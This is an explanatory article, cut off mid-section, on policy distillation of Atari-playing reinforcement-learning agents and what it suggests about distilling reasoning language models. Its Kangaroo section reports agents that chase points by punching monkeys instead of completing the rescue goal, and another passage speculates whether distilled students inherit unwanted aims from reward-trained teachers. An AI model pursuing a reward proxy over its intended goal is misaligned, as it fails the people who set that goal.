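# Policy distillation in deep reinforcement learning as a precedent for distilling reasoning models

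## What is policy distillation, and why compare it with training language models on reasoning traces?

Policy distillation is a way to train one neural network, the student, to act like another, the teacher. The teacher has already learned a task by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. The student trains on the teacher's choices in each situation until its own choices resemble them. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) introduced the method at Google DeepMind in *Policy Distillation*, for agents that play Atari video games. On most games, their students came close to the teachers' scores or beat them. Researchers have since applied the method, or a similar one, to 3D mazes, Go, StarCraft and chess.

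Developers of language models now do something similar. They use reinforcement learning to train one model to work through problems in mathematics or programming, then train a second, usually smaller model on the text the first one wrote. Researchers cannot tell from test scores alone whether the second model has become the same kind of system as the first or only writes like it. The same question is easier to study in game agents, because the score is exact and a researcher can alter the game and rerun it many times.

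### An agent playing Pong

Reinforcement learning divides a task into an agent and an environment. In Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, the environment is the game, running in an emulator, and the agent is a neural network that controls one of the two paddles. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) describes the loop that later Atari work follows. At each step, the agent receives the last few screen images and picks one of the legal actions. The emulator carries out the action, draws the next screen and returns a reward, which is the change in the game score. According to the Farama Foundation's Pong documentation, the agent gains points when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses points when it gets past the agent's own.

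A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the rule is the network. The return is the sum of the rewards that an agent collects in an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives 30 steps from now counts for about 0.74 of a point. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to increase the expected return. Nobody supplies the right action for each screen, and because the return includes later rewards, training can favour a move that earns little at the time. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes the best-known case, which comes from Breakout, a game where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. DeepMind's agent learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce behind it and clear the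 bricks from the back.

The network in that work, a deep Q-network (DQN), outputs an estimated return for each action, not a probability. This is the return the agent would expect if it took that action now and played as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Before a DQN can serve as a teacher, someone has to decide how to turn these estimates into something a student can copy.

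### From teacher to student

The general idea predates its use in games. In 2006, Bucila and colleagues proposed replacing a large collection of classifiers with one small network, which they called model compression. As Ba and Caruana describe the procedure in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the large model scores unlabelled data, and the small model is trained on those scores instead of on the original labels. The small networks of 2006 were often just as accurate as the large models, with a thousandth of the parameters. Ba and Caruana also point out that a student that mimics its teacher perfectly makes the same mistakes.

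Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave the technique its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information about how it generalises. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. In one experiment, they distilled a network that recognised handwritten digits, and removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student could still learn about threes from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. After they corrected a single number in the student, its built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the threes in the test set.

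To get such probabilities out of a network's raw outputs, one passes them through a softmax function with a setting called the temperature, τ:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/τ)

A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. Hinton and colleagues raised it because their classifiers were so confident that the informative ratios were between very small probabilities. Rusu and colleagues needed to sharpen the probabilities instead, because a game agent that acts many times a second can nearly always recover from one poor move, so the values of its actions are close together. They found that a temperature of 0.01 worked best.

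Pong is a convenient example because it has only three distinct moves. The paddle can go up or down, and every other button does nothing, as Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Suppose that on some screen the teacher's values are 1.0000 for up, 0.9875 for staying put and 0.9805 for down. At a temperature of 1, the softmax turns these into probabilities of 33.7, 33.3 and 33.0 per cent, so a student learns almost nothing from them. At a temperature of 0.01, the probabilities are 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

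Now suppose that the student, on the same screen, gives 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Cross-entropy measures how badly the student's probabilities q predict actions drawn from the teacher's probabilities p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p log q = −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.887

Even a perfect student would not bring this to zero, since the teacher's own choice is uncertain. The teacher's entropy, which is the same formula with p in both places, comes to about 0.802. What remains after subtracting it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

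KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) ≈ 0.887 − 0.802 = 0.085

The KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The teacher's entropy is constant while the teacher stays fixed, so on a given set of screens, reducing the KL divergence has the same effect on the student as reducing the cross-entropy. The order of p and q does matter, and swapping them here gives 0.092. Training computes this kind of penalty for many screens and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total.

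A student can have a low penalty, and even match every probability it is trained on, while its internal workings differ from the teacher's. Ba and Caruana note that two quite different sets of raw outputs, such as 10, 20, 30 and −10, 0, 10, turn into exactly the same probabilities.

### Action, probabilities or reward

Policy distillation has two closely related methods, and the three differ in the signal the network trains on. In behaviour cloning, the student trains on a fixed record of situations and the action somebody took in each, without the probabilities behind the choice. If the recorded action for the Pong screen is "up", the student's penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, and it depends only on the probability given to "up". A student that answered 50, 10 and 40 per cent would receive the same penalty, although it goes down four times as often as the teacher. The KL divergence differs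 between the two students, at 0.085 for the original and 0.236 for this one. The difference between the methods would fade with many records of the same screen drawn from the teacher's probabilities, because the recorded actions would occur in proportions of 70, 20 and 10, but in most tasks worth learning, most situations turn up once or not at all.

In reinforcement learning the signal is a reward, which carries much less information than the other two signals. A point in Pong may come dozens of steps after the stroke that won it, and the reward does not identify that stroke. But of the three signals, only the reward depends on the results of the actions. Cloning and distillation penalise a student for departing from the teacher's bad moves just as they do for its good ones, and neither gives the student any reason to find a move the teacher never considered.

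### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. In game terms, the situation is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or part of one), so the model's probabilities for the next token are a policy. To train the model by reinforcement learning, developers let it attempt a problem many times, score each attempt, typically by checking the final answer or running the program it wrote, and adjust the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The working that the trained model writes is called a reasoning trace. A developer can then collect many traces, often keeping only those that end in a correct answer, and train a second model to predict them token by token. This is trace fine-tuning, and its training signal makes it a form of behaviour cloning. If the student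 also trains on the teacher's probabilities for each token, it is policy distillation.

Distillation and direct reinforcement learning could produce different kinds of systems. Suppose a teacher habitually writes "wait" when an intermediate result looks wrong, then redoes the step. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit because it led to more correct answers. A student might learn to check its work in the same way, or it might learn only that "wait" tends to appear about two-thirds of the way down a page of algebra. Either way, its scores might be similar on problems like those in its training data. If students generally copy such surface behaviour, evidence about a teacher is a poor guide to its students. This could reduce safety if a student loses the teacher's reliability on unfamiliar problems, but it could also improve safety if the student fails to take over an unwanted aim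 that the teacher acquired from its reward.

A student may learn more than the surface features of what it copies. The student that recognised threes had learned something that no example in its training data showed. When situations are varied enough, the easiest way for a network to predict a calculation may be to carry it out. These arguments do not settle the question, so the results from games are useful.

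### Three ways to match a teacher

"The student matches the teacher" can mean at least three things. The student may earn the same average return as the teacher under the conditions in which both trained. It may be equally robust, keeping up its performance as well as the teacher does in unfamiliar situations or against an adversary. Or it may pursue the same goal, continuing to bring about the same outcome when circumstances change rather than repeating familiar actions.

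In Pong, a student could match its teacher's score but be less robust. The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely tracks the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation above 99 per cent. If a teacher followed the ball and a student followed the opponent's paddle, they would give nearly the same action probabilities on nearly every screen from an ordinary game. The KL divergence between them would be close to zero and their scores about equal. But if the opponent were hidden, the student would lose the cue it relied on, while the teacher could still follow the ball.

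Delfosse and colleagues found real Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle, though these agents had learned by reinforcement learning rather than from a teacher. When the opponent was made invisible but kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The researchers discovered the problem by distilling a small network into a decision tree, a readable list of yes-or-no tests, which compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They call the flaw previously unknown, though *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents rely on the opponent's paddle when it tracks the ball at all times.

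Inspecting what a network responds to had not revealed this. The usual maps of influential pixels highlighted the ball and the paddles, which looked sensible. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues had found something different in a Pong agent that won over 95 per cent of the time. As the ball approached, the agent attended to little besides its own paddle, and they concluded that it was exploiting the predictability of the game. Researchers can distinguish between such explanations only by changing the game.

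The same problem appears in games other than Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents and human players on altered versions of 15 Atari games, most of them made easier. People did better on 13 of the games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents tested, lost more than half its performance on 10. All these agents had learned from reward, so shallow solutions don't come only from imitation. A student should therefore be judged against its actual teacher, including any shortcuts the teacher uses, rather than against an ideal player.

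The game Kangaroo is an example that involves goal pursuit. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points than the rescue, so agents that learn from the score tend to stay there and punch them. Delfosse and colleagues found that such agents reach fairly high scores without completing the level. When they added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed it every time. An agent can therefore score highly in Kangaroo with or without rescuing the joey, which is the goal described in the game's manual.

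Suppose we distil an agent that does rescue the joey into a student, and then move the joey to another floor. A teacher that pursues the rescue would change its route. The student might dodge every coconut and climb to where the joey used to be. It would have kept the teacher's skill in an altered game, which is a kind of robustness, but lost the goal. The same test applies to a student of the monkey-punching agent, whose goal, if it has one, is to score points. To match that teacher, the student would have to go after points wherever they had moved, even though no designer wanted that.

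## How well did students play after copying Atari-playing teachers?

Students usually scored about as well as the teachers they copied, even when the student network was a small fraction of the size. But students of the same size could score well above the teacher in one game and get only a fifth of the teacher's score in another, and neither outcome has a settled explanation.

### Training on a teacher's games

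For each of ten games, Rusu and colleagues trained a DQN in the usual way and then froze it. This teacher kept playing, choosing its highest-valued action 95 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. The random actions led to a wider range of situations. The researchers stored each input, along with the teacher's estimated return for every available action, in a replay buffer that held the most recent ten hours of play, or 540,000 decisions. After each new hour of play, they updated the student 10,000 times, each time on a small random batch from the buffer. Training one student took 500 hours of play, less than half of what its teacher had needed.

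The student learned about the game only from situations its teacher had reached. It never played during training and received no reward.

### Choosing what to copy

Rusu and colleagues compared three loss functions, which measure the error that training tries to reduce. The most obvious one is the squared error between the teacher's and the student's estimates of each action's return. If a teacher estimates the returns of three actions at 1.00, 1.01 and 0.95, a student that estimates 1.01, 1.00 and 0.95 has an error of only 0.0002 but picks the wrong action, while one that estimates 1.10, 1.11 and 1.05 has an error 150 times as large but picks the same action as its teacher. Trained with this loss, the Breakout student reached 34 per cent of its teacher's score, even though its squared error was small.

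The student can also be trained on the teacher's best action alone, which is behaviour cloning with a network as the demonstrator. In the example, this loss treats the first action as no better than the third, even though the first is worth almost as much as the second. The order of two such close estimates may be an accident of the teacher's training, but the student learns it as firmly as any other choice. The Breakout student reached 78 per cent this way.

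With the KL divergence on softmax probabilities, it reached 95 per cent. Rusu and colleagues tried four temperatures, which turn the example's values into these probabilities:

| Temperature | Action worth 1.00 | Action worth 1.01 | Action worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the targets almost flat, as in the earlier Pong example, and 0.001 turns them back into best-action targets. At 0.01, the clearly worse action gets almost no probability, while the close runner-up keeps about a quarter. This temperature works because the values of good actions often differ by about 0.01. If all the values were ten times larger, the temperature would have to be ten times higher to give the same targets.

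Training with the KL divergence produced the best student on all four games in the comparison. The choice of loss function mattered little in Freeway, a road-crossing game, and in Pong, where the teachers already played almost perfectly and every student reached at least 94 per cent. However, the outputs of a student trained on probabilities no longer indicate how many points an action should bring.

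### Testing from a human's position

Many Atari games are highly deterministic, so a network could score well by repeating a memorised sequence of button presses. To guard against this, Rusu and colleagues had professional players play each game and sampled 100 positions from the first fifth of their episodes. Every test game started from one of these positions. The agent played for up to 30 minutes, with 5 per cent of its moves replaced by random ones. Points the human had already scored did not count.

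Neither teachers nor students had trained on human play, so a high score rules out a memorised sequence of actions. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because the graphics and rules were the same as in training, and a shortcut such as following the opponent's paddle in Pong works just as well from a position a human reached. Researchers later ran harder tests in other games, on levels the agents had never seen.

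### Smaller students

The teachers had about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Students with roughly 25, 7 and 4 per cent as many parameters averaged 108, 102 and 84 per cent of the teachers' scores, respectively. These averages are geometric means, calculated by multiplying the ten games' student-to-teacher score ratios and taking the tenth root, so half the teacher's score in one game and double in another average out to 100 per cent. The table gives Rusu and colleagues' results as percentages of each teacher's score, including those of a larger student that learned all ten games at once.

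| Game | 25% of parameters | 7% of parameters | 4% of parameters | Ten-game student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 87.1 | 85.3 | 75.2 | 55.2 |
| Breakout | 105.6 | 98.1 | 78.6 | 71.1 |
| Enduro | 142.5 | 141.3 | 117.1 | 128.9 |
| Freeway | 103.5 | 103.5 | 103.5 | 102.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 102.5 | 86.4 | 96.2 | 89.3 |
| Pong | 100.6 | 103.7 | 96.9 | 99.6 |
| Qbert | 129.6 | 130.6 | 107.9 | 132.9 |
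| River Raid | 109.3 | 102.7 | 84.1 | 106.4 |
| Seaquest | 142.7 | 163.5 | 137.4 | 154.7 |
| Space Invaders | 78.6 | 49.4 | 20.9 | 31.8 |
| Geometric mean | 108.3 | 101.7 | 83.9 | 89.3 |

Most of the smallest students' shortfall comes from Space Invaders, where the student lost most of its teacher's skill. Without that game, their average would be 98 per cent instead of 84. Four of the ten students beat their teachers, so the lower average doesn't mean that the students were slightly worse at every game.

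The Space Invaders scores fall steadily as the network shrinks, but later work makes it doubtful that a lack of capacity explains the decline. In *Compression and Localization in Reinforcement Learning for ATARI Games*, Moniz, Patra and Garg (2019) trained a Space Invaders student with 43,000 parameters, fewer than Rusu and colleagues' smallest, and it scored 95 per cent of its teacher's points. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the design of the network, but the most notable difference is that this student trained on its own games rather than its teacher's. As Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, a teacher that acts almost deterministically visits few of the possible situations, so a student that trains on the teacher's games has no chance to copy what the teacher would do elsewhere.

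Sun and Fazli (2019), in *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got 94 per cent on Space Invaders with the same layer sizes as Rusu and colleagues' smallest student. They trained teacher and student at the same time. Only the teacher played, but both networks learned from the same stored experience, so the student also saw situations from the teacher's early, unskilled games. The student's loss combined the KL divergence with the ordinary DQN loss, which uses the reward. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. Sun and Fazli also trained for a much shorter time, which may have made their teachers easier to match, and they offer the comparison with Rusu and colleagues only as "a rough reference". Their smallest students, at 1.7 per cent of the teacher's size, reached between 92 and 96 per cent of the teacher's best score, though on only three games.

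Some games seem to need a bigger or better-designed network. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, Sun and Fazli's 4 per cent student reached 48 per cent of its teacher's best score, or 60 per cent when they swapped the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Moniz and colleagues' student reached 66 per cent, and they traced the shortfall to a step that saved parameters by keeping only the strongest response to each visual feature anywhere on the screen, which discards the feature's position. When they removed that step but kept the other parameter-saving changes, the student came within 4 per cent of its teacher.

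A network can be large enough to play a game but too small to learn it well from reward. Moniz and colleagues trained their small design with and without a teacher. In Space Invaders, it scored 1,325 points with a teacher and 952 without one. In the driving game Enduro, it scored 1,403 with a teacher and 718 without one. Rusu and colleagues suggest that this is because a DQN has to represent a succession of worse policies on its way to a good one, and has to learn quickly from the rare stretches of play that earn a high return, while a student has to represent only the final policy.

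Engineers still use policy distillation to make networks smaller. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) distils a fully trained DQN into a network small enough for radio hardware. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) describes a similar step for controllers that must run in real time.

### Several games in one network

Distillation can also merge several teachers into one student. Rusu and colleagues trained a single network to copy three teachers, one each for Freeway, Pong and Qbert. The games shared about 90 per cent of the network's parameters, but each had its own output layers. A label selected the layers for the current game, so the network did not need to infer which game it was. This student averaged 116.9 per cent of its teachers' scores. A network of the same design that learned the three games jointly by reinforcement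 learning averaged 83.5 per cent.

Most of the 116.9 comes from Qbert, where the student scored 150 per cent of its teacher's points. A student that copied only the Qbert teacher had already reached 155 per cent, so merging the games did not cause the gain. Merging them through distillation also did little harm, unlike joint training. Rusu and colleagues attribute the failure of joint training to interference between the policies, differences in reward size between games, and the instability of learned return estimates. Distillation avoids the last two problems because a softmax puts every teacher's output on a scale from 0 to 1 and a frozen teacher's targets don't change.

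With ten games, the average fell to 89.3 per cent. This student was four times the size of one teacher, or about 40 per cent of the size of all ten together, and its training took 34,000 hours of play. In preliminary attempts to train a DQN on all ten games jointly, it did no better than chance on most of them. The distilled student's activations remained specific to each game even in the last shared layer, so the network may be closer to ten separate policies than to one general skill at Atari games. Yin and Pan (2017), in *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Experience Replay*, accepted this separation and gave each game its own visual features, which fed into a shared policy network.

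Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) independently developed nearly the same method in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*. Their student learned eight games in a network no larger than a single teacher, training on games it played itself. Its play became stable after about 5 million frames of each game, while the teachers had trained for up to 50 million. Parisotto and colleagues also tried two designs for joint DQN training. Both made reasonable progress on a few games, such as Boxing and Enduro, but little or none on others, such as Breakout and Pong.

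The paper describes its student as close to expert level on seven of the eight games, but the student's mean scores are more mixed. As a share of the teacher's, they were 288 per cent in Atlantis, 127 in Breakout, 109 in Enduro, 94 in Boxing, 78 in Pong, 68 in Space Invaders, 59 in Crazy Climber and 27.5 in Seaquest. The arithmetic mean is 106 per cent and the geometric mean is 87, so whether the student beat its teachers overall depends on the choice of average. Atlantis accounts for much of the difference, and the student's result there mostly reflects the teacher's low mean score. The teacher averaged 57,279 points over its last ten evaluations, although it had once scored 541,000. On best scores, the student's lead in Atlantis shrinks to 8 per cent.

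Parisotto and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest teacher, which played poorly, was too weak to copy. But in Rusu and colleagues' experiments, every distilled Seaquest student beat a teacher of the same type, including the student trained on ten games. Two other causes are possible. The eight games had to share a network the size of one teacher, and Parisotto and colleagues used a softmax temperature of 1, which leaves the targets almost flat. The student can still learn from such targets because it takes the action with the highest probability, however narrow the lead, but it has to reproduce very small differences between the probabilities, and a small error can change its move.

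### Copying the teacher's features

A student that matches its teacher's probabilities may still arrive at them differently. Parisotto and colleagues tried to transfer some of the teacher's internal processing with a second loss, called feature regression. It uses the activations h in the layer just before the output, where a network has already turned the screen into whatever features it uses to choose an action:

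L = L_policy + β‖f(h_student) − h_teacher‖²

Here f is a small extra network, in practice a linear map, that predicts the teacher's features from the student's. Training also adjusts the student to reduce the prediction error, which pushes it towards features that contain the same information as the teacher's. The weight β was 0.01. Parisotto and colleagues liken the policy loss to telling a student how to act, and feature regression to telling it why, so that it mimics the expert's "thinking process".

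The analogy overstates what feature regression does. The loss is low whenever the teacher's features can be computed from the student's, but a student could carry that information and still choose its actions on some other basis. Parisotto and colleagues also did not test whether the two networks reasoned alike. They left feature regression out of the eight-game experiment and judged it by whether it helped a student learn new games.

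For that test, they trained larger students on up to 13 games, removed the output layer, and used the remaining weights as the starting point for a DQN on each of seven new games. In Star Gunner, the network trained with feature regression scored 36,070 after 5 million frames, against 4,000 for one that had copied only action probabilities and 1,508 for one that started from random weights. In Video Pinball, feature regression did worse than copying probabilities alone. After 10 million frames, the network trained with it scored 26,379, against 123,337 for the one that had copied only probabilities and 11,893 for the one that started from random weights. Copying probabilities may have been enough there because Pong, one of the original games, also involves a ball and a paddle. In Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any of the originals, both pretrained networks ended up at about 23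 points, while the randomly initialized one reached 34. By the end of training, feature regression had beaten plain copying in only two of the seven games, one of which was Robotank, where the margin was negligible.

### Why some students beat their teachers

A student trained only to copy its teacher is not rewarded for outscoring it, yet many students do. Rusu and colleagues took this as evidence that distillation acts as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting accidents in its training data. If the constraint came from the student's small size, smaller students should do better, at least up to a point, but their results are inconsistent. A full-size student scored higher than a quarter-size one in Qbert (155 per cent against 130) and lower in Breakout (95 against 106).

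Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, ran a more systematic comparison on 11 Atari games, with five separately trained teachers for each. Students trained on games their teachers played averaged 86 per cent of the teacher's score at a quarter of its size, 100 per cent at the same size and 107 per cent at more than seven times the size. Students trained on games they played themselves averaged 94, 107 and 109 per cent at the same three sizes. Small size therefore seems to hurt students' scores rather than cause the gains. The averages again hide large differences between games. The largest students trained on their teachers' play more than doubled the teachers' score in Demon Attack but fell 14 per cent short of it in Zaxxon.

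Regularisation could also come from the training targets. A DQN's play changes erratically while it learns, and copying a fixed policy might smooth out some of the noise. Rusu and colleagues trained students alongside a DQN that was still learning. The students always copied the best version of the DQN so far, and their scores were much steadier than the DQN's. Part of this benefit comes from choosing the best version to copy.

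Some gains may not come from copying. In Moniz and colleagues' Enduro experiment, a network with half the teacher's visual filters, trained without a teacher for twice as long, scored 1,706 against the teacher's 1,429. A distilled student that beat the same teacher might have done so because it trained longer or because the teacher had not reached its potential.

Spigler also tested how much copying reduces a teacher's errors. He added random noise to the weights of teachers in four Atari games, which cut their scores to 34 per cent of the original. Large students that copied these damaged teachers reached 40 per cent when they trained on games the teachers played and 46 per cent when they trained on games they played themselves, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily with the teachers'. A network with damaged weights makes the same mistake every time the same situation occurs, so a student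 can average out little of the error.

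## Should the student learn from the teacher's games or from its own?

Training on the student's own games is usually safer, because the student then practises in the situations it will face. In this approach, called student-driven distillation, the student acts and the teacher supplies its action probabilities for each situation the student reaches. Teacher-driven distillation, which uses situations reached while the teacher acts, can work about as well if the student can match its teacher closely and has plenty of data.

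### How a small error grows

Suppose a teacher drives a racing kart along the middle of a track, and a student learns from recordings of its laps. The student copies well but takes one bend slightly too wide. It is now near the edge, where the teacher never drove, so the recordings don't show how to steer back. The student is more likely to make another error there, which would take the kart further out.

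Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let an episode last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the teacher reaches, the student picks a different action with probability ε, averaged over the steps. Until it first departs from the teacher, the student is in the same situations as the teacher would be, so the chance that it first departs at step t is at most its error rate at that step, εₜ. After that it might pay the full cost at every remaining step, and there are never more than T of those. The error rates of the separate steps add up to Tε, so

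extra cost ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

For an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound is 100, the same as if every step went wrong. It can't be made much tighter without further assumptions. A student that always errs on the first step and never on the other 99 also has an average error rate of 0.01. If it can't recover from that first error, all 100 steps count as failures.

Most students would do better than that. If the student has an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. It loses about 37 steps on average if it never recovers from its first error, but only one if each error affects a single step.

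Later in 2010, the same researchers and a colleague published a bound that grows only linearly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) measures ε in the situations the student reaches rather than those the teacher reaches. It also defines u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

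The proof starts from an episode that the teacher plays throughout. Let the student play the first step, then the first two, and so on until it plays the whole episode. Each change replaces one of the teacher's decisions with one of the student's, in a situation the student got itself into. The two disagree there with probability ε on average, and a disagreement adds at most u. After T changes,

extra cost ≤ uTε

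With the same numbers, the extra cost is at most 1 if u is 1 and at most 5 if u is 5. If even the teacher couldn't recover from a mistake, u may be as large as T, and the bound goes back up to 100. Practice on its own games helps a student by teaching it to recover from mistakes, so it doesn't help where recovery is impossible.

### DAgger

The linear bound is useful only if training can make the error small in the situations the student reaches, and these change whenever the student does. Ross and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a student on the teacher's episodes. The student then plays, the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, and the algorithm adds these labeled situations to the data. A new student trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In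 early rounds, the teacher can take some actions itself, so that an unskilled student doesn't fill the data with situations it will soon stop reaching.

The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. It also requires that at least one policy available to the student fit the teacher's labels across all the rounds, since ε in the final bound is the lowest error that any policy available to the student achieves on those labels.

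Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a human teacher and a track the kart could fall off. Students trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because nearly all the laps were alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A student trained on its play often got stuck right up against one, a position the planner had never been in, and again more of the same data did not help. Students trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but then learned from the planner's labels how to get out. They traveled about 3,000 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300 for a complete stage.

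### Why both kinds of data worked on Atari

Parisotto and colleagues applied this theory to Actor-Mimic, the method behind their eight-game student. They report that the best results came from letting the student act while it learned, and they derive a linear bound for it:

extra cost ≤ uTε / log 2

Here ε is the value at which the training loss, mostly cross-entropy, settles. A student that prefers another action gives the teacher's action a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that action is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the loss by log 2 therefore turns it into an error rate.

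The proof's assumptions fit the Atari experiments poorly. The proof covers a student that computes action values as weighted sums of fixed features, not a deep network, and it requires a penalty on large weights. Under every policy, the agent must be able to eventually reach any situation from any other, without falling into a fixed cycle. Its behaviour must also change smoothly as its action values change, but an agent that always takes its highest-valued action switches abruptly when another action's value becomes the highest.

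ε is also too large for the bound to be informative. Cross-entropy can't fall below the teacher's entropy, and Parisotto and colleagues used a temperature that left the targets almost flat. For three nearly equal actions, the entropy is about 1.10, which makes the bound about 1.6uT. A student that disagreed with its teacher at every step would have a bound of only uT. The theory therefore gives a reason to prefer student-driven data, but it doesn't explain the scores.

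Rusu and colleagues noted that their method, unlike DAgger, never let the student generate data, and their students still did well. This doesn't contradict Parisotto and colleagues' finding, because the quadratic bound is a worst case and Rusu and colleagues' set-up was far from it. At 15 decisions a second, their teacher made a random move about every 1.3 seconds, so the data showed many small accidents and how the teacher responded to them. Each student's training drew on about 27 million decisions. Since a game agent can nearly always recover from one poor move, u was probably small most of the time.

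Neither group compared the two kinds of data thoroughly. In Spigler's later comparison, the students that learned from their own games did better at every size.

### When recordings are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al., 2024) responds to the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate as given, by examining how the error depends on the amount of data. A student has more chances to make mistakes in a longer episode, but there are also more chances to catch those mistakes during training.

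A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation, and some candidate student would depart from it at some point in 1 per cent of episodes. The chance that 1,000 recorded episodes contain no such departure is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, so training will almost certainly rule this candidate out. The length of the episodes doesn't enter into the calculation. With N candidates and n recorded episodes, the surviving candidates depart in at most about (log N)/n of episodes. A departure costs at most T, so

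extra cost ≲ T × (log N)/n

This bound is linear in T and requires only recordings. If the reward for a whole episode has a fixed limit, such as one point for winning a game, the bound doesn't depend on the episode's length. The older bound is still correct. One departure in every hundred 100-step episodes is an error rate of 0.0001 per step, which makes T²ε equal to 1, the same result as the new argument gives. The error rate in the earlier example was a hundred times higher.

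Foster and colleagues' result requires the student to train on the negative log-probability of the recorded actions and to be able to represent the teacher's policy. The number of candidate policies must also not grow with the length of the episode, which is reasonable for a network that uses the same weights at every step. The guarantee is weaker if the teacher sometimes acts at random. Foster and colleagues also show that, when the required conditions hold, student-driven training can't improve on the guarantee without further assumptions about the candidate policies.

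The second condition may fail when a student is much smaller than its teacher, or when a robot can't make all the movements of the human it copies. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that are bound to make some mistakes and conclude that such learners need to interact with the environment. Spigler's results are consistent with this, since the largest students gained least from playing for themselves. However, playing for themselves still helped students that were the same size as their teachers and could in principle have copied them exactly, so limited capacity is at best part of the explanation.

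### A thousand mazes

Czarnecki and colleagues compared distillation methods by which policy acts during training and what the student learns from. In this table, p and q are the teacher's and student's action probabilities, and H(p, q) is the cross-entropy from the Pong example.

| Method | Who acts | Loss at each step | Reward at each step | Gradient of a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-driven distillation | Teacher | H(p, q) | None | Yes |
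| Student-driven distillation | Student | H(p, q) | None | No |
| Entropy-regularised | Student | None | Log of teacher's probability for the student's action | Yes |
| N-distill | Student | H(p, q) | Minus the next step's H(p, q) | Yes |
| Expected entropy-regularised | Student | H(q, p) | Log of teacher's probability for the student's next action | Yes |
| Teacher's value as reward | Student | None | Game reward plus the rise in the teacher's estimated return | Yes |

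They generated 1,000 random mazes on a 20 by 20 grid, with walls and rewards from −10 to +10. They trained a teacher on each maze and distilled it in several ways. Student-driven distillation needed about a third as many training steps as teacher-driven distillation to reach the teacher's full return. It also matched the teacher's probabilities better across the whole maze, while teacher-driven distillation matched them better only on the squares the teacher tended to visit.

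The advantage of student-driven data was largest when the teacher was nearly deterministic and disappeared as the teacher's choices became more random, since a more random teacher visits much of the maze anyway. By this reasoning, the random moves Rusu and colleagues used would have partly offset the disadvantage of teacher-driven data.

These students were tables with a separate entry for each square, so what they learned on one square didn't help them on any other. A neural network can generalise to places it hasn't visited, so the threefold difference may be smaller for networks. Czarnecki and colleagues leave that question open.

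A further test used a teacher whose preferred move had been corrupted in a quarter of the situations it visited. Students that always copied the teacher improved at first, then got worse as they learned the wrong moves too, and ended up at about 2 to 4 points. A student that copied the teacher only where the teacher's expected return was higher than the student's own reached about 7 points.

### An update that minimises nothing

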